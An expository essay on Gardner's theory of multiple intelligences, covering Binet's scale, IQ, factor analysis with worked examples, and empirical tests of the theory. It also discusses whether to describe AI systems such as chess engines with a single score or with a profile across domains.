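# Multiple intelligences and the description of machine intelligence as a profile across domains

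## How intelligence has been scored, and what a profile is

The theory of multiple intelligences holds that people have several relatively separate intellectual capacities, including linguistic, musical and spatial ones. The American psychologist Howard Gardner proposed it in 1983 in opposition to an older tradition of mental testing that had looked for a single capacity. Researchers now face a similar choice with machines. They can give an artificial system one overall score, or describe it with a profile, which is a set of separate scores for each domain or ability, with no total. A domain is an area of activity or knowledge in which one can judge performance, such as chess or music. An ability is a capacity, such as working memory, that testers infer from performance on many tasks that draw on it.

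Chess engines, the programs that analyse positions and choose moves, are an extreme case. When Stockfish's developers released version 18 in January 2026, they wrote that the free engine is stronger than any human, even on old or cheap hardware. But its input is board positions in a chess notation and commands in a fixed protocol, so it cannot read an ordinary English sentence. In version 19, according to the release notes, an invalid position or command makes the program print an error message and shut down.

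The obvious way to give the chess engine's intelligence a single number is to test it in several domains, mark each out of 100 and take the average. If the domains are chess, reading, arithmetic word problems and naming tunes, the engine scores 100, 0, 0 and 0, which averages 25. A child who scores 25 in every domain has the same average. The same engine's average rises to 33 if the tester drops the tunes, and falls to 10 if the tester keeps them and adds six more domains in which the engine scores 0. The average also doesn't help anyone predict how well the engine will do a given task, because the engine doesn't perform at 25 on any task.

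The same system as a profile, beside an ordinary adult:

| Domain | Stockfish | An ordinary adult |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Above the best human | Knows the moves, or little more |
| Reading a short story | Cannot take the test | Follows it |
| Arithmetic set in words | Cannot take the test | Solves most problems |
| Naming a familiar tune | Cannot take the test | Usually succeeds |

Two terms describe the shape of such a table. Breadth is the range of domains in which a system performs at or above a stated level, and depth is how high its performance reaches within one domain. Stockfish has a breadth of one and, in that one domain, more depth than any person. The stated level does a good deal of work here. At the level of an ordinary adult, the adult in the table has a breadth of four; at the level of a professional, probably zero, while the engine's breadth is one at either level. (Some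 schemes for rating AI make breadth and depth the two sides of a grid.)

### From Binet's scale to the IQ

The single score comes from testing schoolchildren. Alfred Binet, the French psychologist who began this testing, had earlier studied chess masters playing blindfold and concluded that they relied on more than memory, according to New World Encyclopedia's *Alfred Binet*. In 1904 the minister of public instruction appointed him to a commission on Paris schoolchildren who could not keep up with their lessons. The commission needed a way to identify those who should have special teaching. According to Minton (1998), Binet and the physician Théodore Simon tried out tests on children aged two to twelve from schools, hospitals, orphanages and asylums. They kept the thirty tests that best separated the children thought to be slow from the rest and arranged the tests roughly by difficulty, from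 following a lighted match with the eyes to explaining the difference between abstract words such as boredom and weariness.

In *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals*, Binet (1905) claimed only that the scale put children in order, which was enough for practical purposes. It could not measure intelligence as a ruler measures length, because intellectual qualities cannot be laid on top of one another. Binet wanted the tests to bear mainly on judgment, meaning good sense and the capacity to adapt to circumstances, and regarded memory as independent of it. One girl under observation had a far better memory than the examiners but did very poorly otherwise. Binet had also noticed that some children with low general scores had a good musical memory or mechanical ability, and left these "partial aptitudes" for a later work. Binet therefore knew that a child's abilities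 could be uneven, but passed over this because the task was to establish the child's general level.

In 1908 Binet and Simon rearranged the tests by age. If at least 75% of six-year-olds passed a test, it went to the six-year level. A six-year-old who did as well as the average eight-year-old had a "mental level" of eight. American translators turned this into "mental age", which, Minton notes, implied an orderly progression of development that Binet had not intended. The German psychologist William Stern proposed dividing mental age by actual age, and Lewis Terman's Stanford-Binet test of 1916 was the first to report the resulting intelligence quotient, or IQ, according to the encyclopedia entry *Terman, Lewis Madison*. The quotient is multiplied by 100, so the six-year-old has an IQ of 133 (8/6 × 100), while a twelve-year-old who is also two years ahead has an IQ of 117 (14/12 × 100).

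The quotient makes little sense for adults, whose test performance does not keep rising with age. Modern tests therefore no longer calculate one, though their scores are still called IQs. They compare a person with others of the same age, with the average set at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, usually set at 15. An IQ score thus gives a person's rank within an age group, and a score of 130 means that the person did better than about 98% of that group.

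### Correlation and factor analysis

One number for thirty different tests is a fair summary only if people who do well on some of them tend to do well on the others. A correlation measures that tendency. It runs from −1, where a high score on one test always goes with a correspondingly low score on the other, through 0, where there is no straight-line relation, to 1, where the two rise in exact step. Here are eight invented people and four tests marked out of 20, with numbers that make the arithmetic easy:

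| Person | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Block patterns | Melody memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17 | 17 | 17 | 9 |
| B | 17 | 11 | 9 | 17 |
| C | 11 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| D | 11 | 11 | 17 | 9 |
| E | 9 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| F | 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| G | 3 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| H | 3 | 3 | 11 | 11 |

Every test has an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 5. To find the correlation between vocabulary and arithmetic, take each person's distance from the average on both tests and multiply the two. Person A contributes 7 × 7 = 49, person C contributes 1 × 7 = 7, and person F contributes (−1) × (−7) = 7. The eight products add up to 128, so they average 16. Dividing by the two standard deviations multiplied together, 25, gives 0.64. The same steps for every pair give:

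| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Block patterns | Melody memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | – | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Arithmetic | 0.64 | – | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Block patterns | 0.48 | 0.48 | – | 0.36 |
| Melody memory | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.36 | – |

All the correlations are positive, though some people are exceptions to the pattern. H scores lowest in vocabulary and arithmetic but remembers melodies better than A.

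Factor analysis explains a table like the second one by a few underlying dimensions. A test's correlation with a dimension is called its loading. If there is only one dimension and the tests have nothing else in common, the correlation between any two tests equals the product of their loadings. Vocabulary's squared loading is then the product of its correlations with arithmetic and block patterns, divided by the correlation between those two tests: 0.64 × 0.48 / 0.48 = 0.64. Its loading is therefore 0.8. The same method gives 0.8 for arithmetic and 0.6 for each of the other two tests. These four loadings reproduce all six correlations, since 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. A squared loading is the share of the variation in a test's scores that the common dimension accounts for, which is 64% for vocabulary and 36% for melody. The rest comes from a skill specific to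 that test or from chance error.

The English psychologist Charles Spearman devised the single-factor method and tried it on school marks and tests of the senses. In Spearman's *General Intelligence* (1904) the correlations at one preparatory school run from 0.83 between classics and French down to 0.40 between musical talent and telling two pitches apart. After a correction for errors of measurement, Spearman put the loading of classics on the common factor at 0.99, that of music at 0.70 and that of telling weights apart at 0.44. A footnote adds that the best musician in the school was far from high in the other subjects, and that this is no contradiction, since a correlation states a tendency of limited strength and even allows one to estimate how often exceptions will occur. (How well the general factor, or g, has stood up since then is a separate matter.)

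Spearman also found a case that a single factor could not fully explain. The common element of two Latin exercises correlated with that of two French exercises at 0.86, where a single factor would have given 1, so the Latin exercises shared something that the French ones did not. The invented table would have the same problem if a rhythm test replaced the block patterns. Melody and rhythm would probably correlate at well above 0.36, and no set of four loadings would then fit.

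Thurstone (1934), in *The Vectors of Mind*, built a method for such cases that uses as many common factors as the correlations require. It treats a test score as a sum of contributions from the factors, each weighted by the test's loading on that factor, so one test may call for much verbal ability and a little arithmetical ability. Thurstone accepted that mental tests all correlate positively and can therefore always be described with one prominent factor, but the exact content of that factor changes with the tests in the set. Even where one factor is sufficient, an analyst may use two or three, much as a physicist may draw a particle's motion as one arrow or as separate arrows along the axes. Thurstone thought it pointless in that situation to ask how many factors there "really" are. On this view, the choice between a single score and a profile is partly a choice of description, but the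 correlations limit it, because a single score loses information when one factor can't reproduce them.

Another limit is that correlations and factors describe differences among the members of a population. A single person or program has no correlation between vocabulary and arithmetic. Among the eight people in the table, someone's vocabulary mark is a fair guide to their arithmetic mark, but a tester who inferred Stockfish's arithmetic from its chess in the same way would be badly wrong. Loadings derived from tests on people apply to machines only if machines' abilities vary together in a similar way, and finding that out requires testing machines.

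### Rank in a population and level of difficulty

A profile needs units, and there are two main kinds. One is the percentile, the share of a comparison group that scored lower. The other is a level on an absolute scale, based on the difficulty of the tasks someone can usually do, regardless of how many other people can do them. A high jumper's place in a competition is a relative score like a percentile, while the height they clear is an absolute one.

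The choice can change the shape of a profile completely. Imagine a program in two versions. The first plays chess like a strong club player and reads like an average twelve-year-old. The second reads no better but plays like Stockfish. With adults as the comparison group, and an invented ten-step scale of difficulty for each domain, the scores might be:

| | Chess, percentile | Reading, percentile | Chess, difficulty level | Reading, difficulty level |
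|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 99 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Version 2 | 100 | 10 | 9 | 5 |

The first version's profile is flat when scored by difficulty but very uneven when scored by percentile. Most adults hardly play chess and nearly all of them read, so a moderate level in both puts the program near the top in chess and near the bottom in reading. The second version's profile has a tall spike when scored by difficulty, but is practically the same as the first's when scored by percentile. Percentiles also can't distinguish between levels of performance above the best person's.

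Chess ratings show how much can lie beyond that point. Magnus Carlsen led the human list in December 2026 at 2804, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). Computer Chess Index (2026) rated Stockfish 18 between 3553 and 3665, depending on the time control. These are Elo ratings, in which the difference between two players predicts the result of their games. A 750-point lead means an expected score of about 99 out of 100. A percentile among human players would put Carlsen and the engine in the same place. Elo avoids that ceiling, but a rating still depends on the opponents, and engine lists rest on games between engines, so the gap is only indicative. Pohl (2026), who tests engines, rates Stockfish 17.1 at 3854 and calls the unit "Celo", for computer Elo, arguing that engines have had no realistic human ratings since they became superhuman.

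Anyone who uses difficulty scales to compare domains has to justify the claim that level 5 in chess is as demanding as level 5 in reading. If the levels were spaced differently, the flat profile above would no longer be flat. Percentiles at least use the same unit in every domain.

Most machines that researchers now try to profile are language models. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions. Since people can put almost any task into words, one model can attempt tasks in many domains, whereas a chess engine can only play chess.

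Researchers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The score is usually the percentage of tasks a system gets right. This percentage doesn't show how the system ranks against others or how hard the tasks were. Scoring 90% on easy questions may take less ability than scoring 30% on hard ones.

An item-response model deals with this by placing systems and tasks on one scale. It calculates the chance of success from the system's ability and the task's difficulty. In the simplest version, the chance is 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)), which is 50% when ability equals difficulty and about 73% when ability is one unit higher. The Elo formula has the same form, with the opponent's rating in place of the task's difficulty.

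## Gardner's theory of separate intelligences

Binet left the "partial aptitudes" of schoolchildren for a later work, but Gardner built a theory from such cases. In the 1970s he studied patients with brain damage in the mornings and how children learn to sing, draw and tell stories in the afternoons. Some patients had lost one ability but kept others that seem inseparable from it. For example, a person might be unable to read words but still write normally and read numbers. In *Frames of Mind*, Gardner (1983) took these cases as evidence of how the mind is built. He argued that people have a small set of intelligences, perhaps as few as seven, each with its own way of working. On this view, someone's skill with one kind of material, such as melodies, is a poor guide to their skill with another, such as sentences.

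In an introduction written ten years later, Gardner contrasted this view with Samuel Johnson's definition of true genius as "a mind of large general powers, accidentally determined to some particular direction". Johnson's definition implies that a great composer could have been a great general, whereas Gardner's theory implies that the same person might well have been a mediocre one.

Gardner usually compares the intelligences to a set of computers, each handling its own kind of information more or less independently, rather than to one general-purpose computer. One may be excellent and another poor. He meant that certain mechanisms in the nervous system respond automatically to certain input, such as pitch or grammar, not that the brain works like an electronic machine. Each mechanism is "dumb" on its own, and intelligent behaviour comes from using, developing and combining them. In ordinary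 life the intelligences nearly always work together. A violinist in a quartet needs a musical ear, control of the body and a sense of what the other players are about to do. One intelligence appears alone only in unusual people, which is why Gardner relied so heavily on them.

### What counts as an intelligence

Gardner required an intelligence to consist of skills for solving real problems and, where appropriate, making something useful. It also had to give people the means to find new problems. He later shortened this definition to the ability to solve problems or create products that at least one culture values.

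The condition about culture excludes many abilities. Recognising faces seems to have its own area of the brain and its own course of development, but Gardner left it out because he knew of no culture that valued it highly. He excluded a keen sense of taste for the same reason, though he conceded that people who cared more about cooking might disagree. He also excluded the skills of a scientist or a religious leader, because these belong to social roles that draw on several intelligences at once.

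The guide *Multiple Intelligences*, in the Learning & Mind Series, gives the later definition of an intelligence as a biological and psychological potential for solving problems or creating things that a culture values. The change from "ability" to "potential" is smaller than it looks, since *Frames of Mind* had already called having an intelligence a potential. But it makes measurement harder, because a person who has never touched an instrument may have great musical potential or almost none. Davis, Christodoulou, Seider and Gardner (2011) acknowledge in their chapter *The Theory of Multiple Intelligences* that no test or brain scan measures an intelligence directly. One can only infer it from achievement. A good architect, for instance, probably has high spatial intelligence.

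### The eight criteria

A candidate that meets these conditions still has to pass a further examination, for which Gardner used eight criteria, or "signs":

1. Brain damage can destroy it or spare it in isolation. Some patients lose the ability to calculate but keep their language. Many more lose much of their language but can still count out change and manage their money.
2. Prodigies, savants and other exceptional people have it to an unusual degree. (A savant has one outstanding ability and severe difficulties elsewhere.) Jean-Paul Sartre could charm audiences at the age of five by talking like an adult, and was soon writing whole books.
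3. It has a core operation, meaning a basic mental process that a particular kind of input sets off. Imitating another person's movements is a core operation of bodily intelligence.
4. It develops along a path of its own from beginner to expert. Children babble in their first months, say single words early in their second year and speak with nearly adult grammar at four or five. A few go on to become poets.
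5. It has a plausible evolutionary history. Birds can reliably recognise groups of up to six or seven objects, which may be a precursor of arithmetic.
6. Psychological experiments support it. Suppose that imagining a route makes it harder to remember a map but no harder to remember a sentence. The route and the map then probably depend on a mechanism that the sentence doesn't use.
7. Test scores support it. Tests of one intelligence should correlate highly with each other, and less highly with tests of the others. Scores on the Miller Analogies Test, for instance, correlate highly with other measures of logical power.
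8. People can express it in a symbol system, as they express quantities in written numbers.

Gardner gave most weight to evidence from brain damage, then to evidence from exceptional people. A candidate intelligence had to meet more than one or two of his criteria, but not all of them, and he set no exact threshold. He admitted that the selection was closer to an artistic judgment than to a scientific assessment, and called it "a kind of subjective factor analysis". Two researchers using his criteria may reach different lists of intelligences, whereas ordinary factor analysis gives the same loadings when the scores and method are the same. Gardner did publish his grounds so that others could check them.

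Someone with different training might also have chosen other criteria. Davis and colleagues do not dispute that Gardner's background influenced the theory, but they deny that this makes it flawed. They point out that he drew on several disciplines, among them neurology, anthropology and psychology.

### The list

The descriptions in this table follow Davis and colleagues. Gardner later studied the first seven people as examples of the original seven intelligences.

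| Intelligence | What people use it for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | Analysing and producing speech and writing | T. S. Eliot |
| Logical-mathematical | Calculating, proving, solving abstract problems | Albert Einstein |
| Musical | Producing, remembering and making sense of patterns of sound | Igor Stravinsky |
| Spatial | Recognising and manipulating images of large or small spaces | Pablo Picasso |
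| Bodily-kinesthetic | Solving problems or making things with the body | Martha Graham |
| Interpersonal | Understanding other people's moods, desires and intentions | Mahatma Gandhi |
| Intrapersonal | Understanding one's own moods, desires and intentions | Sigmund Freud |
| Naturalist | Telling apart plants, animals, rocks and kinds of weather | A botanist or meteorologist |

Gardner added the naturalist intelligence to his list in the mid-1990s, after spending part of a sabbatical working on it. He thinks city dwellers use the same capacity to tell cars or perfumes apart.

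Intelligence tests mostly cover the first two rows, which Gardner describes as the strengths of a law professor. Everyone except people with severe brain damage has all eight intelligences to some degree, and no two people, not even identical twins, have exactly the same profile. Davis and colleagues state that a person can be average or weak in all eight.

### Music as a test case

Music is a good test of Gardner's criteria because many people would call it a talent rather than an intelligence. Gardner had strong evidence from brain damage that musical ability is separate from language. The Russian composer Vissarion Shebalin continued to compose very competently after a stroke left him with severe aphasia, a loss of language. Other patients lose musical abilities but keep their language. Both kinds of case are needed, because if brain damage only ever removed music and spared language,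 music might simply be the more fragile product of a single ability.

Some evidence complicates the case for a separate musical intelligence. Maurice Ravel lost musical abilities as well as language. Most people seem to process pitch mainly in the right half of the brain, but trained musicians use the left half more than beginners do. Gardner replied that the location of musical ability may differ from one person to another, as long as damage to it does not regularly impair some other ability too. He knew of no such regular connection.

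Gardner's most striking example of an exceptional person is Harriet, a savant who could play "Happy Birthday" in the style of Mozart, Beethoven, Verdi or Schubert. She also recognised a version her physician had made up in the style of Haydn, so she had not simply learned the others by heart. The pianist Arthur Rubinstein grew up in a family without, as he put it, "the slightest musical gift", but as a small child he could name the notes of any chord with his back to the piano.

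The core operations of musical intelligence are processing pitch and rhythm. There is evidence that two-month-old babies can match the pitch and melodic outline of their mothers' songs. Toddlers make up their own songs, but at three or four they mostly give these up for the tunes they hear around them. Most children then develop little further musically unless someone teaches them. Prodigies usually have to begin serious practice at about nine, and even the most gifted composers need about ten years to become first-rate.

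Diana Deutsch, a psychologist who studies musical perception, supplied the experimental evidence. She asked people to remember a set of tones and then played them other sounds. The listeners made errors 40% of the time when those sounds were more tones, and 2% of the time when they were spoken numbers. This surprised the listeners, who had expected the numbers to disturb them too. The experiment shows that memory for pitch has some mechanisms of its own, but not that musical ability as a whole is independent, since composing a symphony takes much more than remembering tones.

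Two criteria remain doubtful for music: evolutionary history and test scores. For the first, Gardner relied on birdsong, which in some species depends mainly on the left side of the brain. But birds are distant relatives, and he found nothing similar in the other primates, so human music may have arisen separately. His chapter on music reports no correlations between musical tests and others. In Spearman's study of schoolboys, music loaded on the common factor too, which suggests that musical ability is not fully separate. Music easily meets the last criterion, that an intelligence can be encoded in symbols, because many cultures write music down.

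So musical intelligence qualifies under Gardner's rules because there is good evidence from patients, prodigies and the laboratory, even though the evolutionary case is speculative and there is no evidence from tests. This evidence supports the view that music uses partly separate mechanisms in the brain. But patients with brain injuries can tell us little about whether musical people also tend to be good at other things.

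### Doubtful members and rejected candidates

Logical-mathematical intelligence fits the criteria less well. A small brain injury in the right place can ruin someone's language, but Gardner found no area equally indispensable to logic and mathematics. These abilities suffer more from diseases that affect large parts of the brain, such as dementia. In 1983 he admitted that this could mean they are not a separate intelligence but "some kind of supra- or more general intelligence", an idea he had at times felt sympathy for. He kept them on the list because some people lose only the ability to calculate, and because there are mathematical prodigies. His doubt becomes important again in his recent work.

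Intrapersonal intelligence had a different weakness, which was its evidence from the brain. Gardner's introduction to *A Brain Basis for Intra-personal Intelligence?*, on the website Multiple Intelligences Oasis, lists such evidence for the other seven intelligences and treats this one as the exception.

Existential intelligence, the capacity to think about large questions such as life and death, has come closest to being added to Gardner's list. Gardner found the evidence for it suggestive but not sufficient, and likes to speak of "8½ intelligences". Davis and colleagues say only that, in his judgment, neither this nor any other proposed addition met the criteria well enough. Because the criteria set no pass mark, it is hard to see exactly why he accepts intrapersonal intelligence but counts existential intelligence as only a half.

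Gardner dismissed some other candidates because they seemed not to be single abilities. Different brain injuries affect speech and music, which counts against a general ability to process sequences of sounds. Intuition varies with the subject, so someone with good intuitions about people may have poor ones about machines. In his analysis, common sense mostly refers to skill with people or mechanical things, and where it means planning ahead, it draws on logical-mathematical intelligence and self-knowledge.

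Gardner had the most difficulty explaining the ability to see analogies between distant subjects, because it connects domains that his theory treats as separate. He suggested that someone might develop this ability in one domain and carry it over to others, but wrote that he did not find the explanation fully convincing.

### Senses, styles and domains

One common mistake is to confuse the intelligences with the senses, as in the term "visual intelligence". Deaf people who sign have full command of a language, and a blind person can have excellent spatial abilities, so neither linguistic nor spatial intelligence depends on one sense. In an essay on neuroscience in *Multiple Intelligences*, Gardner (2025) offers himself as an example. He is colour-blind, has no stereoscopic vision and cannot recognise faces, yet much of his research has been about the arts, including the visual ones. Musical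 intelligence is the hardest to separate from a single sense, but a deaf person can still follow rhythm.

People also confuse intelligences with learning styles. A style is the way someone supposedly approaches all sorts of tasks, such as carefully or playfully, while an intelligence is the ability to deal with one kind of content. A child may approach everything playfully and still be good with numbers and bad with words.

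The third distinction is between intelligences, which belong to a person, and domains such as chess or surgery, which belong to a culture. Gardner admits that he did not draw it properly in 1983. A domain usually requires several intelligences, and an intelligence is useful in many domains. Sculptors and surgeons, for example, both need spatial intelligence. In the terms used for profiles, Gardner's intelligences are therefore abilities. A school report with marks for each subject isn't a profile of them, because a poor mark in music might be due to clumsy fingers rather than weak musical intelligence.

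An intelligence is also morally neutral. Gardner (2023) writes in *Multiple Intelligences* that the poet Goethe and the propagandist Goebbels were both masters of German.

According to the theory, everyone has a profile of intelligences, but there is no agreed way to measure it. In Project Spectrum, Gardner's research group devised fifteen tasks for young children and at first hoped to measure each intelligence in a pure form. The group came to think this was unwise and perhaps impossible. Spatial intelligence, for example, appears only in activities such as doing a puzzle, drawing or passing a basketball, and a child's experience with the activity affects the result. Many commercial tests of the intelligences ask people what they like doing or think they are good at, but Gardner warns that the answers don't reliably measure what people can do.

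### Circuits for reasoning in many domains

Gardner's 2025 essay discusses a research review by the neuroscientist Miriam Hauptman and her colleagues Yun-Fei Liu and Marina Bedny. Much of the review fits his theory. It describes how the brain adapts when a sense is missing, as when deaf people learn language by sight or blind people read by touch. The same brain region can take on different functions depending on experience, but adult brains still contain specialised circuits, including a system for understanding other people's minds.

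But Hauptman and colleagues also conclude that people have reasoning abilities not tied to any one domain. These abilities depend on circuits that link the frontal and parietal regions of the brain, and on the prefrontal cortex at the front. The circuits let people learn abstract rules and draw deductions, which helps with mathematics and computer programming, among other things.

This looks like evidence for the single capacity that the theory denies, and Gardner acknowledges that critics could see it as the key to IQ. He accepts that the circuits exist but assigns them to logical-mathematical intelligence, and says they are not key to the other intelligences, "ranging from musical to intrapersonal".

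Each intelligence was supposed to deal with a particular kind of content. But if "logical-mathematical" covers reasoning with abstract rules about any subject, it includes a lawyer's argument and a musician's analysis of a fugue as well as algebra. The theory would then contain a general reasoning ability under a different name, alongside seven more specialised ones. Gardner had considered something close to this in 1983. And if every circuit for general reasoning counts as logical-mathematical by definition, finding such circuits cannot be evidence against the theory.

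However, his statement that the circuits are not key to the other intelligences is a factual claim that could turn out to be false. Researchers could test it by checking whether people with damage to these circuits still learn new tunes, or judge a stranger's mood, as well as other people do, and whether reasoning scores predict how quickly beginners learn an instrument. The essay cites no such results. It argues that a person with superb computational skills and nothing else would resemble a savant and do badly in other domains. That shows only that general reasoning is not sufficient for music or for understanding people. It may still be necessary for doing either well, or at least a great help.

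### What could count against the theory

In *Multiple Intelligences in 2026*, an interview for a Chinese journal, Gardner (2026) says that no experiment or series of experiments can prove the theory right or wrong. He calls the theory a synthesis of findings from many disciplines and compares it to work in geology, astronomy and evolutionary biology. He has not revisited the eight criteria since 1983 and sees no reason to withdraw the main conclusions. He still finds an existential intelligence plausible, but he no longer evaluates candidate intelligences.

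Gardner calls the charge that the theory lacks empirical support "nonsense", because the book cites hundreds of studies. That is a fair answer to the claim that he made it all up, but it doesn't establish which results would count against the theory. Davis and colleagues liken it to evolution and plate tectonics, which also gain or lose credibility gradually as findings accumulate. But plate tectonics implies, for example, that the sea floor is older the further it lies from the ridges where it forms, and geologists could have drilled into it and found otherwise. Gardner's theory makes few predictions as definite as that.

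In an interview, Gardner says that he might combine musical and spatial intelligence if he were convinced that they were highly correlated, though he doesn't say how strong the correlation would have to be. He would also separate logic from mathematics if they proved to be different. Either change would alter the list of intelligences but not the principle that there are several separate ones. He would revise the theory itself if there were convincing evidence of a "central intelligence entity" that routinely combined the several intelligences. Much depends on what "routinely" means here, because he has no objection to some central mechanism of integration, perhaps in the frontal lobes.

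In 1983 Gardner called the intelligences "fictions—at most, useful fictions" for discussing processes that shade into one another. If they are only that, the list should be judged by its usefulness. But researchers can check his claim that strength in one intelligence is a poor guide to strength in another by testing a large group of people on several of the intelligences. Gardner himself wrote that unfavorable results from such tests would be "cause for concern".

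## The case for one general ability in people, and the tests of Gardner's theory

Gardner's claim that strength in one intelligence is a poor guide to strength in another conflicts with a large body of data. Since Spearman, psychologists have given many sets of mental tests to many groups of people, and the scores almost always correlate positively, even when the tests seem to have little in common. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold, and *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g and Correlations in the Positive Manifold?* describes it as one of the most replicated findings in the field. RIOT IQ's *Are There Multiple Intelligences in the Human Mind*, an article from a company that sells intelligence tests, quotes a passage in which Gardner accepts that almost every test of ability correlates at least a little with the others.

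The general factor that summarises these correlations usually accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in people's scores on a broad set of tests. Thurstone objected that its content changes with the tests in the set, but this matters less when the set is large and varied. Wendy Johnson and colleagues calculated the general factor separately from three test batteries that the same 436 adults had taken, and the three versions correlated at 0.99 or more.

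The general factor also predicts performance at school and at work. Ian Deary and colleagues compared the test scores of more than 70,000 English children at the age of eleven with their national examination results at sixteen. The general factor in the tests correlated at 0.81 with the general factor in the examinations. The test factor accounted for 59% of the variation in mathematics results, but only 18% in art and design. The correlation with job performance is weaker. Psychologists long put it at about 0.5, until a reanalysis by Paul Sackett and colleagues in 2022 lowered it to about 0.3.

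Gardner and Moran (2006), in *The Science of Multiple Intelligences Theory*, make a similar point about life after school, noting that the high-IQ children whom Terman's team followed for more than seventy years had no extraordinary success. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because extraordinary success is rare in any group. It would be more useful to compare them with children of ordinary IQ.

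People who accept a general factor can still use the profile. Gottfredson, in *Value of intelligence*, a chapter in a book on the WISC intelligence test for children, treats the total score and the child's pattern of high and low scores as useful for different purposes. But the pattern is harder to measure. Waterhouse (2006), in *Multiple Intelligences, the Mozart Effect, and Emotional Intelligence*, cites Watkins and Canivez, who argue that profiles of IQ subtests are neither stable nor reliable.

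Part of the reason is arithmetical. Suppose two subtests correlate at 0.6 and each has a reliability of 0.85, meaning chance error makes up 15% of the variation in its scores. Subtracting one score from the other removes much of what the subtests share but none of the error. The reliability of the difference is then only (0.85 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6), or about 0.63. A psychologist who tells parents that their child is better with shapes than with words is therefore using a less reliable measure than one who reports the total score.

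### Sixteen tests for eight intelligences

None of this directly tests Gardner's list, since ordinary test batteries leave out music, movement and self-knowledge. Waterhouse (2023) reports in *Why multiple intelligences theory is a neuromyth* that Gardner and a co-author, Joseph Walters, wrote that a significant correlation among the intelligences, on appropriate tests, would invalidate the theory's claim that they are independent.

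Beth Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon looked for such correlations in *Beyond g* (2006). They gave 200 people two tests for each of the eight intelligences and a separate test of general mental ability. Most of the domains included a test that did not depend on words. The participants also completed a personality inventory and rated their own abilities.

All the purely cognitive tests correlated significantly with the test of general ability, but the musical tests, the bodily tests and one of the two intrapersonal tests did not. The sixteen tests nevertheless correlated positively with one another, and factor analysis produced a large general factor. The tests with the highest loadings on it were a mathematical reasoning test and a classification test that Visser had chosen to represent the naturalist intelligence.

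So Gardner was wrong about much of his list. People who reason well with numbers also tend to do well on spatial and verbal tests, which a theory of independent intelligences does not predict. The results for music and movement were closer to his prediction, but a correlation that is not significant isn't necessarily zero. With 200 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.14 to count as significant, so the study could easily have missed a weak one. These results also don't show that music is a separate *intelligence*. According to RIOT IQ's *The g Factor vs. Gardner's Multiple Intelligences*, Visser and colleagues concluded that each of Gardner's domains blends general ability with other cognitive abilities and, in some cases, non-cognitive ones. Balancing on one leg, for instance, surely depends on muscles and the inner ear as well as mental ability.

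The participants' self-estimates were a poor substitute for the tests. In *What Makes You Think You're so Smart*, a study of 200 people, most participants overestimated their ability in most of the eight domains, and their estimates generally correlated only modestly with their measured ability.

Gardner replied that the tests correlated because they relied on two of the intelligences in his theory, the linguistic and the logical-mathematical. The researchers answered that a correlation depends on differences in how well people do the tasks, not on whether the tasks involve language or reasoning. Waterhouse summarises both positions.

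If some participants struggle to read the written instructions on a spatial test, reading ability will affect their spatial scores as well as their vocabulary scores, and the two tests will correlate for that reason alone. Reading can't cause the correlation if everyone reads the instructions easily, because differences in reading ability then don't affect spatial scores.

The answer works well for language but less well for logic. People differ in how well they reason even when they all understand the question, so any test that takes much working out will partly measure reasoning. The classification task may be an example. Sorting items into classes on a test is hardly the same as having a botanist's eye for leaves, and the high loading may reflect the task more than naturalist intelligence. But if nobody can test spatial or naturalist intelligence without also testing reasoning, it is hard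 to maintain that reasoning is just one intelligence among eight. Visser and colleagues asked Gardner to provide measures of his own, but he has left that to others.

### Gardner's own kind of test

Gardner wants tests to be "intelligence-fair", meaning that they examine each intelligence through the activities in which people normally use it. Such tests would have people make music to show musical intelligence and deal with other people to show interpersonal intelligence. Gardner and Moran give two examples, Project Spectrum and the Explorama. Project Spectrum found distinctive profiles in children as young as three or four. At the Explorama, part of a science park in Denmark, visitors can try about fifty games that involve juggling, taking tunes apart or moving objects with the help of robots. They can also guess their own profile beforehand and see whether they were right.

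However, a distinctive profile doesn't show that abilities are independent. Even if a general factor accounted for half the variation in every game, most visitors would still do better at some games than at others. To test for independence, researchers have to correlate the scores of a large group. Two teams did this in 2010 with tasks of the kind Gardner favours, and Waterhouse reports results that neither side would have hoped for.

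Almeida and colleagues gave 294 children tasks for six of Gardner's intelligences and a conventional battery of aptitude tests. One factor covered Gardner's tasks and another covered the conventional tests, with no general factor across the two. Waterhouse reads this as evidence that the intelligences are not independent of one another, which seems right. But the result also fits poorly with the idea of a single general ability, which should have shown up in both sets. Gardner's tasks may measure something that conventional tests miss, or the children's scores on those tasks may have moved together partly because of how the researchers assessed them.

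Castejón and colleagues compared several models of the Project Spectrum activities, and none fitted the data fully. The best one allowed the intelligences to correlate but kept them partly distinct. An earlier factor analysis had found independent linguistic, logical-mathematical and spatial scales. The studies used different measures, so their results are hard to combine, but most of the evidence suggests that the abilities are distinct but related.

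### Waterhouse's critique and Gardner's defence

Lynn Waterhouse, a psychologist at the College of New Jersey, has argued against the theory on broader grounds. In her 2006 article, she points out that nobody had published a study validating the intelligences, and that Gardner had conceded in 2000 that there was little hard evidence for them. She also cites research showing that most of the genes that contribute to differences in mathematical ability also affect reading and general intelligence, and that people use overlapping brain pathways for language and music. She doubts that musical intelligence could have evolved as a separate specialisation, because it is unclear what problem composing or enjoying music would have solved for our ancestors.

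The evolutionary argument is the weakest of these, since a mechanism can exist without anyone knowing why it evolved. The genetic evidence is more serious because it suggests that mathematics and reading share causes, so their correlation is not just a product of how psychologists write tests.

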